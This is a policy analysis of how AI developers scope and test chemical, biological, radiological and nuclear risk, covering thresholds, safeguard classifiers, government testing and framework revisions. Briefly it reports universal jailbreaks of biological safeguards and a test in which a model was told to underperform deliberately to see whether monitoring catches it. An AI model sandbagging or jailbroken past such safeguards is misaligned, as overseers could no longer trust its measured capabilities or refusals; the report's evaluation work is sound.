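OpenAI first developed a threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. In its two main pathways, an AI model helps either novices or experts obtain or make a known biological threat and use it. Helping experts goes beyond the framework's High threshold. The threat model's worked example concerns a respiratory virus. OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to keep questioning the AI model for weeks or months, so it built its defences to catch repeated attempts.

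The company used this threat model to sort biological content into three main categories: help with weaponization, high-risk "dual-use" help (which also has legitimate uses) and low-risk general science. It trained the agent to refuse the first and to give no detailed, practical help with dual-use topics. Because training can fail, it added two automated layers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model identifies the content's category and determines whether the user may see it. Both check the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final answers.

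In tests on material resembling ordinary traffic, the classifier caught 96% of biological content, and about 74% of what it flagged was biological. On a deliberately difficult set, the reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss less of this content.

These layers would do little about a purely chemical request. A classifier that separates biology from everything else should put a conversation about a nerve agent in the "everything else" group, so the second check would never run. The classification also defines high-risk dual-use help in terms of self-replicating agents, and chemicals do not replicate. General rules against violent or illegal help also applied to the AI agent and might well stop such a request, but OpenAI gives no separate result for chemical weapons, even though the title of its safeguards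 section covers both biological and chemical risk. The card is a public summary of a longer internal report, so the company may have had chemical safeguards it did not describe.

The safeguard testing also focused on biology. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to bypass the safeguards and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. Over several rounds of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven before release.

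OpenAI also took measures that could in principle help against either biological or chemical weapons. It banned accounts that sought dangerous help, tightened access to the model's weights and set up a process for fixing new jailbreaks quickly. But most of what it described had a biological focus. For instance, its reward programme for outside researchers covered jailbreaks that got around the model's biological safeguards. OpenAI had promised in footnote 5 to build safeguards against both threats, but the evidence it published in July 2025 shows that it did so mainly for the biological one.

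### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

High soon became the usual rating for OpenAI's leading models. In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the same rating to all three models in that family, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* kept the rating for new versions of two of them.

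Outside testing also focused on biology. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, for abilities relevant to biological misuse, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biological benchmarks.

The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity but remained High in the biological and chemical category. In that category, OpenAI ran four tests for High and four for Critical. It set an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score that counts as a sign that the model may have reached that level. The table gives Astra's results. For the High tests, the figure in brackets is the score if every refusal is treated as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on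 what the model might know. Where OpenAI also ran a Critical test on a version that does not refuse, the table gives the better of the two results.

| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
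| Viral vector proteins | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Virus–host interaction | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds, but its pass on the tacit knowledge test depends on counting refusals as successes. Doing so raised its score by almost 27 points, or 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to show differences between strong models, and may retire both. Without them, virology would be the only High test that Astra clearly passed. OpenAI again called its High rating precautionary and wrote that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change it.

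In the Critical tests, a model must predict the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The company calls these thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also reported results from two older Critical tests for the last time, both on protein or DNA design, and Astra fell far short on those as well.

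The wording of the Critical threshold could cover a new chemical weapon, but OpenAI's tests for it do not. OpenAI named creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as important bottlenecks, and chose only biology tests. A model that was exceptionally good at designing toxic compounds would not score any higher on them.

Chemistry questions may have appeared in another part of the Astra card, in a test of whether monitoring would catch a model that deliberately did badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The full benchmark covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but OpenAI gives only an overall figure.

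The next table shows how the category's tests changed across the cards. It counts capability tests but not safeguard tests, such as the toxin quiz, or background tests without published scores. The deep research total includes the separate expert exercise on new biological threats, and the Astra total includes the two tests being retired.

| Model | Date | Rating | Biological tests | Tests that include chemistry |
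|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium (CBRN) | 9 | 1, joint with biology |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium (CBRN) | 9 | 1, joint with biology, no result given |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium (CBRN) | 7 | 0 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | 4 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High, as a precaution | 10 | 0 |

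OpenAI had already dropped the joint test by February 2025, two months before footnote 5 appeared, so the footnote looks more like a justification for an existing practice than the start of a new one.

### What a High rating means for chemistry

When ChatGPT agent came out, Fortune (2025) reported that High meant the model could give novices meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats". This fairly paraphrases the framework, but OpenAI had not established that the agent could give such help, and it had looked for the ability only in biology.

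A High rating means that OpenAI considers the model too capable in biology to release without special safeguards. Neither a High rating nor a lower one shows whether the model is better at chemistry than its predecessor.

The o1 card gave readers more detail on nuclear weapons. It rated CBRN risk Medium overall, but a separate section rated the nuclear and radiological part Low and described the tests behind that rating. OpenAI could report chemical risk separately too with little extra work, since it has already run WMDP's chemistry questions on several models. A multiple-choice score would be weak evidence of practical ability, particularly on a benchmark where deep research had already reached 90% in biology. Repeating the expert design exercise with separate ratings for chemical scenarios would be more useful, and Signature Science already had chemists on the team that tested ChatGPT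 agent.

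## Where nuclear and radiological risk went

OpenAI gave one of its last separate nuclear and radiological ratings in the o1 system card. In April 2025, it made Nuclear and Radiological a Research Category. It defines this capability as the ability to make a meaningful difference to someone creating a radiological threat, or to enable or significantly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". OpenAI explained the change in one paragraph, mostly about nuclear weapons.

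### The case for moving nuclear risk

OpenAI identifies two barriers to building a nuclear weapon: the expertise is classified, and fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. Because the work takes large resources and the law controls both the information and the equipment, OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It doesn't say which of its five criteria the nuclear category fails, but this conclusion best fits the measurability criterion. The company restated the argument in its 2026 document on Californian and European law.

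The difficulty of getting fissile material suggests that a chatbot adds little risk, while the secrecy of weapons research suggests only that OpenAI can't tell how much it adds. Both obstacles already existed in 2023, when OpenAI tracked all four weapon types. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the upper tier, and a risk must now be measurable to be included.

Secrecy is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because classified information can sometimes be derived from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, which discusses how the US Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A language model trained on public text might piece together some of the same material.

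However, Phillips never built his weapon, and OpenAI's point concerns the expertise needed to produce a working one. His case even gives OpenAI some support, because a model that produces a paper design today adds less if a student could do the same in 1976. But the case also shows why a private company would find testing awkward. If a model produced a sound design, the government might treat as secret both the output and any expert's notes on which parts were correct.

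The physical barriers are a stronger reason not to worry, at least about the novices described in OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. But good technical advice might help a government that already has reactors, engineers and uranium to develop weapons faster or hide its programme. OpenAI's definition of the category allows for this, since it covers faster development without detection and doesn't mention novices, but OpenAI doesn't discuss states when it explains the move.

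OpenAI's claim about classified study depends on the word "fully", because the company had studied nuclear risk in part until two months before the change, using expert conversations and unclassified questions. Its 222 multiple-choice questions for o1 covered reactor physics, enrichment, theft of nuclear material, radiological devices and weapon design. OpenAI reported that the released version of o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. This shows that OpenAI could track changes between models without classified information, though not that o1 could help anyone build a weapon. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

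A risk that can't be measured in public may still be large, and OpenAI has handled uncertainty more cautiously elsewhere. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology because it could not rule the capability out. For sandbagging, another Research Category, one of its planned responses is to use "a conservative upper bound" on what a model might be able to do. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI responded to the difficulty of measurement by promising less regular testing. The difference is partly defensible, since biological scores were approaching the threshold in early 2025, while OpenAI had judged that o1 and o3-mini could not meaningfully help with nuclear or radiological weapons. But it didn't cite those judgements when it explained the move, and it had warned at the time that they were based on incomplete tests.

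In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted the narrower category and wrote that nuclear and radiological risks were still getting "the proper share of attention". But he strongly disagreed with the rule behind it, which limits the framework to specific threats that OpenAI can name and measure. He thought that defending only against threats one can describe in detail was "doomed", especially for autonomous AI, and he regretted that OpenAI no longer treated unknown dangers as a separate category. His objection seems relevant to nuclear weapons too, because a company without classified knowledge will struggle to describe those threats in detail.

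### Radiological weapons

Most of OpenAI's argument does not apply to radiological weapons. A dirty bomb does not use a chain reaction, so its maker needs no classified design or fissile material and could use other radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and writes that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological risk. It gives nuclear risks priority in its research because it expects them to be substantially more severe.

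OpenAI could have made a better case for the same decision. A would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting radioactive material, which a language model cannot supply, and a dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. OpenAI would still have had to consider the cost of contaminating part of a city, because its definition of severe harm includes economic damage as well as deaths. It could also have kept testing for radiological risk without classified information, since its question set already included radiological devices.

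OpenAI kept chemical weapons in the upper tier with biological weapons, and it uses its biological tests to cover both. It moved radiological weapons down with nuclear weapons, although the reasons for moving nuclear weapons hardly apply to radiological ones. In each pair, OpenAI's reasoning about the more severe weapon largely decided where the other was placed.

### What a Research Category requires

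Nuclear and radiological capability now has no High or Critical threshold. Besides the promised threat models, tests and summaries of findings, OpenAI says it will review each Research Category "periodically", but does not say how often. It will send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether the evidence justifies changing OpenAI's practices or the framework.

OpenAI also lists a possible response for each Research Category. For nuclear and radiological capability, it would "heighten safeguards (and consider further actions)" in consultation with the US government, taking into account the difficulty of handling classified information. This could lead to strong protections, but OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would trigger this response or whether it would withhold a model in the meantime. For autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself without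 human help, the listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI makes no such commitment for nuclear risk, though it says that any Research Category might become a tracked one.

OpenAI kept its existing protections after the move. It still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building weapons, and it tests whether the models refuse them. It also promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk. A user who asks ChatGPT for help with a nuclear weapon should therefore get a refusal whichever tier the subject is in.

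A refusal test measures whether a model declines a request, though, and not whether it has the capability that a threshold describes. The released version of o1 refused every prompt on which the specialists had based their Medium ratings, so OpenAI would have learned nothing from a refusal test alone about what an attacker could get from the model after a successful jailbreak.

The promised summaries would help fill this gap, but it is hard to find one on nuclear or radiological risk. OpenAI does publish findings on other Research Categories. The *GPT-5.2 System Card*, from December 2025, and the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, both have a section called "Research Category Update: Sandbagging". The introduction to the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, gives the models' status in only the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI may have shared nuclear findings privately with the government, and publishing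 them may not have been "feasible". Either way, outsiders now have less information than they did when the o1 card came out.

### Testing with governments

Anthropic already had an arrangement with the Energy Department when OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that a full evaluation would need the department. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, had been testing Claude since April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts began with Claude 3 Sonnet and went on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They looked for ways people could misuse the models, for instance to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

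In such a setting, specialists can compare a model's answers with what they know from classified work, which OpenAI's contractors could not do. They can recognise a correct answer that looks unremarkable to an outsider, or a plausible one that would not help a weapon builder. But the public learns very little. Anthropic's later account of the partnership, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, describes how the two sides worked together but gives no results on how much Claude could help a weapon builder.

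The government had also begun to organise such tests more widely. A 2024 presidential memorandum called for classified testing of AI models. In November of that year, the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. Its subjects included radiological and nuclear security and, listed separately, chemical and biological security.

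OpenAI also had ties to the nuclear laboratories. In January 2025, it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The planned uses included nuclear security, with advice from OpenAI researchers who held security clearances. The agreement is not evidence that anyone measured how much the model would help someone build a bomb. But it weakens the idea that OpenAI could not have arranged a classified study, because the company already had staff with clearances and an agreement with the people best placed to run the tests when it moved nuclear risk to the lower tier.

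### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear safeguard with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The safeguard is a classifier, an automated system that tries to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The main difficulty was that NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA spent a year testing Claude and then drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign,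 and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier had labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign.

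If the only errors were missed harmful prompts, these percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. A set of 300 would contain about 80 benign prompts and about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could be nearly 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. The mix of prompts was also very different from ordinary use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If one in 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were malicious, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about a hundred false alarms for every malicious conversation.

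Anthropic found some of these problems when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about current events. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic and described the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The testers also wrote deliberately alarming prompts, whereas a careful attacker would probably be more discreet.

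Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the project achieves much. Gault (2025) reports in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* that she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

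Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a secret it has never seen, but it might still help someone combine public facts, as Phillips did, or solve engineering problems that aren't secret. The classifier could also alert Anthropic to a user with dangerous aims even if Claude's answers were useless. Khlaaf's criticism is stronger as a point about evidence, because the 94.8% detection rate measures how well the classifier recognises a certain kind of question and doesn't measure whether Claude's answers would be dangerous. NNSA may know whether they would be, but Anthropic has published no figures on this.

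The classifier is relevant to OpenAI's argument mainly because it shows what a company can do without holding the secrets itself. NNSA did the classified work and gave Anthropic a list it could use. OpenAI describes a similar response for its own category, which is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the government. The classifier doesn't replace a capability test, and Anthropic doesn't mention radiological weapons in its account. Still, Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

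### What was still running in 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon on another subject soon affected the partnership. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology at once and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In March, NNSA said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

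In August, a judge in California called the Pentagon's label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But a month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Neither Anthropic nor the Energy Department appears to have announced how the department's own review ended or whether NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would probably need the agency's help to update the list of warning signs.

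Anthropic's published assessments no longer have a separate heading for nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic summarised its findings on catastrophic risk for Claude Mythos 5.1 under two headings, one for chemical and biological risks and one for autonomy risks. Weapons development appears in that summary only as one of several fields in which automated research could threaten international security.

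Meanwhile, the government was setting up a new voluntary programme for testing AI models, with a key role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Earlier that month, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described how the White House and AI companies were working secretly on safety measures, and how lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". OpenAI's access to classified settings may also have grown, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced shortly after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that OpenAI would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network. That could make it easier to arrange tests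 of its models for nuclear risk, although a military deployment does not in itself include such tests.

More classified testing would address OpenAI's complaint that it can't study the subject in the open, but it would leave the public dependent on official assurances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith" for AI's high-stakes outputs. Full publication is impossible for nuclear risk, but an agency could name a model it had tested and say in general terms whether the model gave significant help. OpenAI published a summary of this kind in the o1 system card, and one based on classified tests would be more useful.

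Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, propose a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The proposal followed an April 2026 meeting in California of more than 100 specialists, including people from AI companies and the national laboratories. Herzog and colleagues argue that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but it takes weapons experts to judge when it creates a concrete danger. OpenAI's periodic review of its Research Categories lacks this outside judgment, since its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders. A forum with access to classified results could advise that group on whether nuclear risk belongs back in the upper tier, and could consider radiological weapons separately.

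## Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers in 2025

On 3 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI narrowed its category, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which covers cybersecurity and "Chemical & biological" risks and doesn't mention radiological or nuclear weapons. The next day, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead widened the biological category in its own framework to cover all four CBRN types.

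The timing followed from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the next summit, in Paris, was about to begin. The companies that met that deadline grouped the weapons quite differently.

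### Meta's outcomes-led method

Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each one, it describes threat scenarios, or ways someone might bring the outcome about, and lists the capabilities a model would need to help. Meta argued that outcomes are a more durable starting point than capabilities because the outcomes worth preventing mostly stay the same even as capabilities change with the technology.

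In the 2025 version, testers check whether a model has all the capabilities listed for a scenario. If so, they test whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. Such a model is rated Critical, and Meta pauses development while it looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If Meta finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and repeats the tests, and the model may drop to High. A High model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable any scenario. Meta said it would release Moderate models but not High ones.

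Meta's framework includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledged Meta's influence when it published its own five criteria in April 2025. It kept three of Meta's criteria with little change, replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which it defined with numbers, and added a separate criterion for measurability. Meta's definition of plausibility already covered part of measurability, because it requires at least one scenario that testers can simulate.

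Meta's framework has three chemical and biological outcomes. In the 2025 version, only one of them included chemical weapons:

- People with low or moderate skill gain access to known biological and chemical weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people gain access to high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

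In its framework, Meta therefore treated chemical risk much as OpenAI soon would, as an existing danger that AI might increase by enabling less skilled people to cause harm.

The outcome that does include chemistry fits awkwardly with Meta's criteria, which require a catastrophic outcome to be large in scale and devastating. This one concerns weapons of "medium" impact, a term Meta doesn't define. Perhaps Meta reasoned that many smaller attacks could add up to a catastrophe, or that a medium-impact weapon can still kill a great many people. It didn't explain how chemical weapons met the four criteria.

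Meta said it covered only two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, in order to prioritise. It wrote that starting from outcomes allowed it to identify the most urgent ones and concentrate on them "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly present. This is a reasonable argument for a short list, but it doesn't justify including chemical weapons or excluding radiological and nuclear weapons.

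### Criticism of Meta's scope

The first objections to the framework's scope concerned AI agents, which act with some independence, rather than the choice of weapons. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after the framework, criticized Meta for considering only misuse by people. The advocacy group found this strange when experts expected agents to be a major trend of the year.

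The group also thought Meta had drawn its thresholds too narrowly. It asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model or a small team of human experts could do the same. It added that a model that helped with just one important step might escape some safeguards, because Meta looked for all the enabling capabilities at once.

The point about uniqueness seems right, and it gets stronger as the number of capable models grows. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is necessary for an attack. The point about single steps is weaker, because a model that gave significant help without enabling a whole scenario could still be High, and Meta had said it would withhold such a model. But Meta also wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to put definite numbers on significant uplift, so much depended on the judgement of its staff.

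These questions mattered more for Meta than for most of its rivals because Meta intended to keep releasing model weights. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the weights, so a mistake in assessing a model's chemical capability would be permanent.

### The 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which still pairs chemical and biological risks and keeps the four criteria. It adds a third area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. The addition addresses the complaint that Meta considered only misuse.

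Meta also changed its main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier to meet. It softened its responses to Critical and High risk from "Stop development" and "Do not release" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" now. More models should therefore trigger safeguards, but Meta can develop and release any of them if it judges the safeguards good enough.

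In this version, the outcome about highly skilled people and high-impact weapons now covers "biological or chemical weapons", so chemical weapons appear in two of the three outcomes. The third, about weapons with new capabilities, is still purely biological. Meta doesn't explain the addition or include it in its list of key changes. OpenAI, by contrast, had reduced the role of chemical weapons in its thresholds a year earlier.

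Meta's description of its safeguards still focuses more on biology than chemistry. Its example of a requirement for releasing a model above the Moderate level uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could support biological weapons development. The model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of known attacks on its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the risk is greater. It gives no similar example for chemistry.

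In the new version, Meta also explains for the first time why it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists them among "emerging" risks, which it wants to investigate but doesn't yet test against a threshold. For nuclear weapons, it says the main bottleneck is access to materials, not the expert-level information an AI model could provide. It describes both areas as "nascent" and says it will keep asking specialists whether and how to test for them.

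Meta's argument about materials is clearer than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on what is classified. But Meta makes it only for nuclear weapons, although it applies to radiological ones too. The argument also doesn't separate chemical and biological weapons from radiological and nuclear ones as cleanly as Meta's list does. Meta says elsewhere that its assessments may take into account an attacker's access to "restricted materials, or lab facilities", and such barriers exist for chemical and biological weapons too. The difference is therefore one of degree, and Meta doesn't compare the weapons on this point.

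The claim that the field is nascent is less convincing. Meta also says that threat modelling for loss of control "remains nascent", yet it gave that area two outcomes and a set of tests. It says it picked the parts of the problem it could already measure. For physical autonomy, another emerging risk, it drafted a sample outcome and suggested a simple simulated drone test. Meta gave radiological and nuclear weapons one short paragraph, but it could have tried the same approach there, for instance with unclassified questions like those OpenAI used for o1.

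### Google DeepMind's change from biology to CBRN

Google DeepMind started with a narrower category than OpenAI or Meta. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. There are two for biosecurity, one for models that could help amateurs develop known biological threats and one for models that could help experts develop new ones.

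Google gave a reason for each threshold. It argued that many dangerous biological agents were out of reach for non-experts because they didn't know enough about the agents' potential for harm or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model might provide that knowledge. For experts, the concern was that although very few agents can cause exceptional harm, a model might help someone find more or enhance the existing ones. Both arguments are about biology and explain why information in particular would be dangerous.

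That document lists chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the end, as possible additions. Google wrote that its model tests already covered all three. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* contrasted this with OpenAI's broader category and mostly approved of Google's narrower one. It described biosecurity as much scarier than the other three risks, because biological harm can spread and AI could easily help to cause it, but said Google would also have to check the others, at lower priority.

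Google added all three in version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The table gives the category and threshold in each version, slightly shortened.

| Version | Date | Category | A model reaches the threshold if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Biosecurity | significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop new ones that could cause a very severe incident |
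| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | CBRN | significantly assists someone with few resources in using dual-use scientific protocols, which substantially increases their ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN | gives people with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN | does the same as in 3.0; a new, lower level covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" |

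In version 2.0, Google explains why it removed autonomy from the list of misuse risks, but not why it widened biosecurity to CBRN. It says only that early research suggested severe harm was most likely in the areas it had chosen. Google dropped its specific argument about gaps in amateurs' knowledge, and the only rationale it gives beside the new threshold is about how well it should protect a model's weights.

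Google may have changed the framework to match tests it was already running. It may also have adopted the usual term, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government had all used CBRN by then, and European and American law would keep all four types. Google doesn't give either reason.

Under its wider name, Version 2.0 covers more kinds of weapon, but it has no counterpart to the threshold for experts who design new biological weapons, so it focuses on attackers with few resources. Its one example of how such an attacker might cause mass casualties is a "self-replicating CBRN agent", and biological weapons are the only one of the four types that can replicate.

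In principle, Version 3.0 made the category less dependent on biology. Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with its severity, so Google could judge a nerve agent, a dirty bomb and a virus on one scale. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company estimates this harm from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. It calls the estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. They could still show whether the risk from chemical weapons is closer to that from biological or radiological weapons, but Google didn't publish a comparison.

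The lower level in version 3.1, which Google calls a Tracked Capability Level, may matter most for chemical and radiological weapons. Google applies safeguards to it in proportion to the risk. An attack with a toxic chemical or a dirty bomb could easily cause significant harm without reaching the severe scale, and until April 2026 Google had no threshold for a model that helped with such an attack. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction the year before by dropping its Low and Medium levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, points out that version 3.1 was the only one Google released without a press announcement.

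Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in summer 2026. That October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again covered all four weapon types in a single section and assessed the model against each of the two levels.

### What Google tests in the four fields

Google kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its testing covered all four, though unevenly.

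The multiple-choice benchmarks cover biology and chemistry. Google also asked the model open-ended questions in each field and had experts look for gaps in its accuracy, detail and novelty. In another exercise, specialists worked through attack scenarios for all four weapon types stage by stage and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. They found minimal uplift for each type.

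The results differed slightly between fields. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information, and its answers lacked practical detail. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web. This result is useful to the argument about secrecy because testers don't need classified knowledge to find that an answer adds nothing to public sources.

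Outside testers paired the risks as OpenAI had in its o1 card. The group that examined chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave minimal help to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. The group that examined radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. The two groups evidently used different scales, so their ratings can't be used to determine which pair is more dangerous.

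The most realistic evidence was again about biology. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with internet access alone. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and paid for part of it. Google drew on preliminary results but published no figures from them in the report. It didn't describe a similar trial for chemistry, where a model's advice might be more or less useful in the laboratory than it appears in writing.

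Most of these findings are qualitative judgements. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3* that the model's multiple-choice scores had risen, but that the other results were qualitative, so outsiders couldn't be sure whether its abilities had risen too. Google does report that the model made significant progress on a set of laboratory biology questions but not on troubleshooting virology experiments. Readers can't make the same comparison for nuclear or radiological questions.

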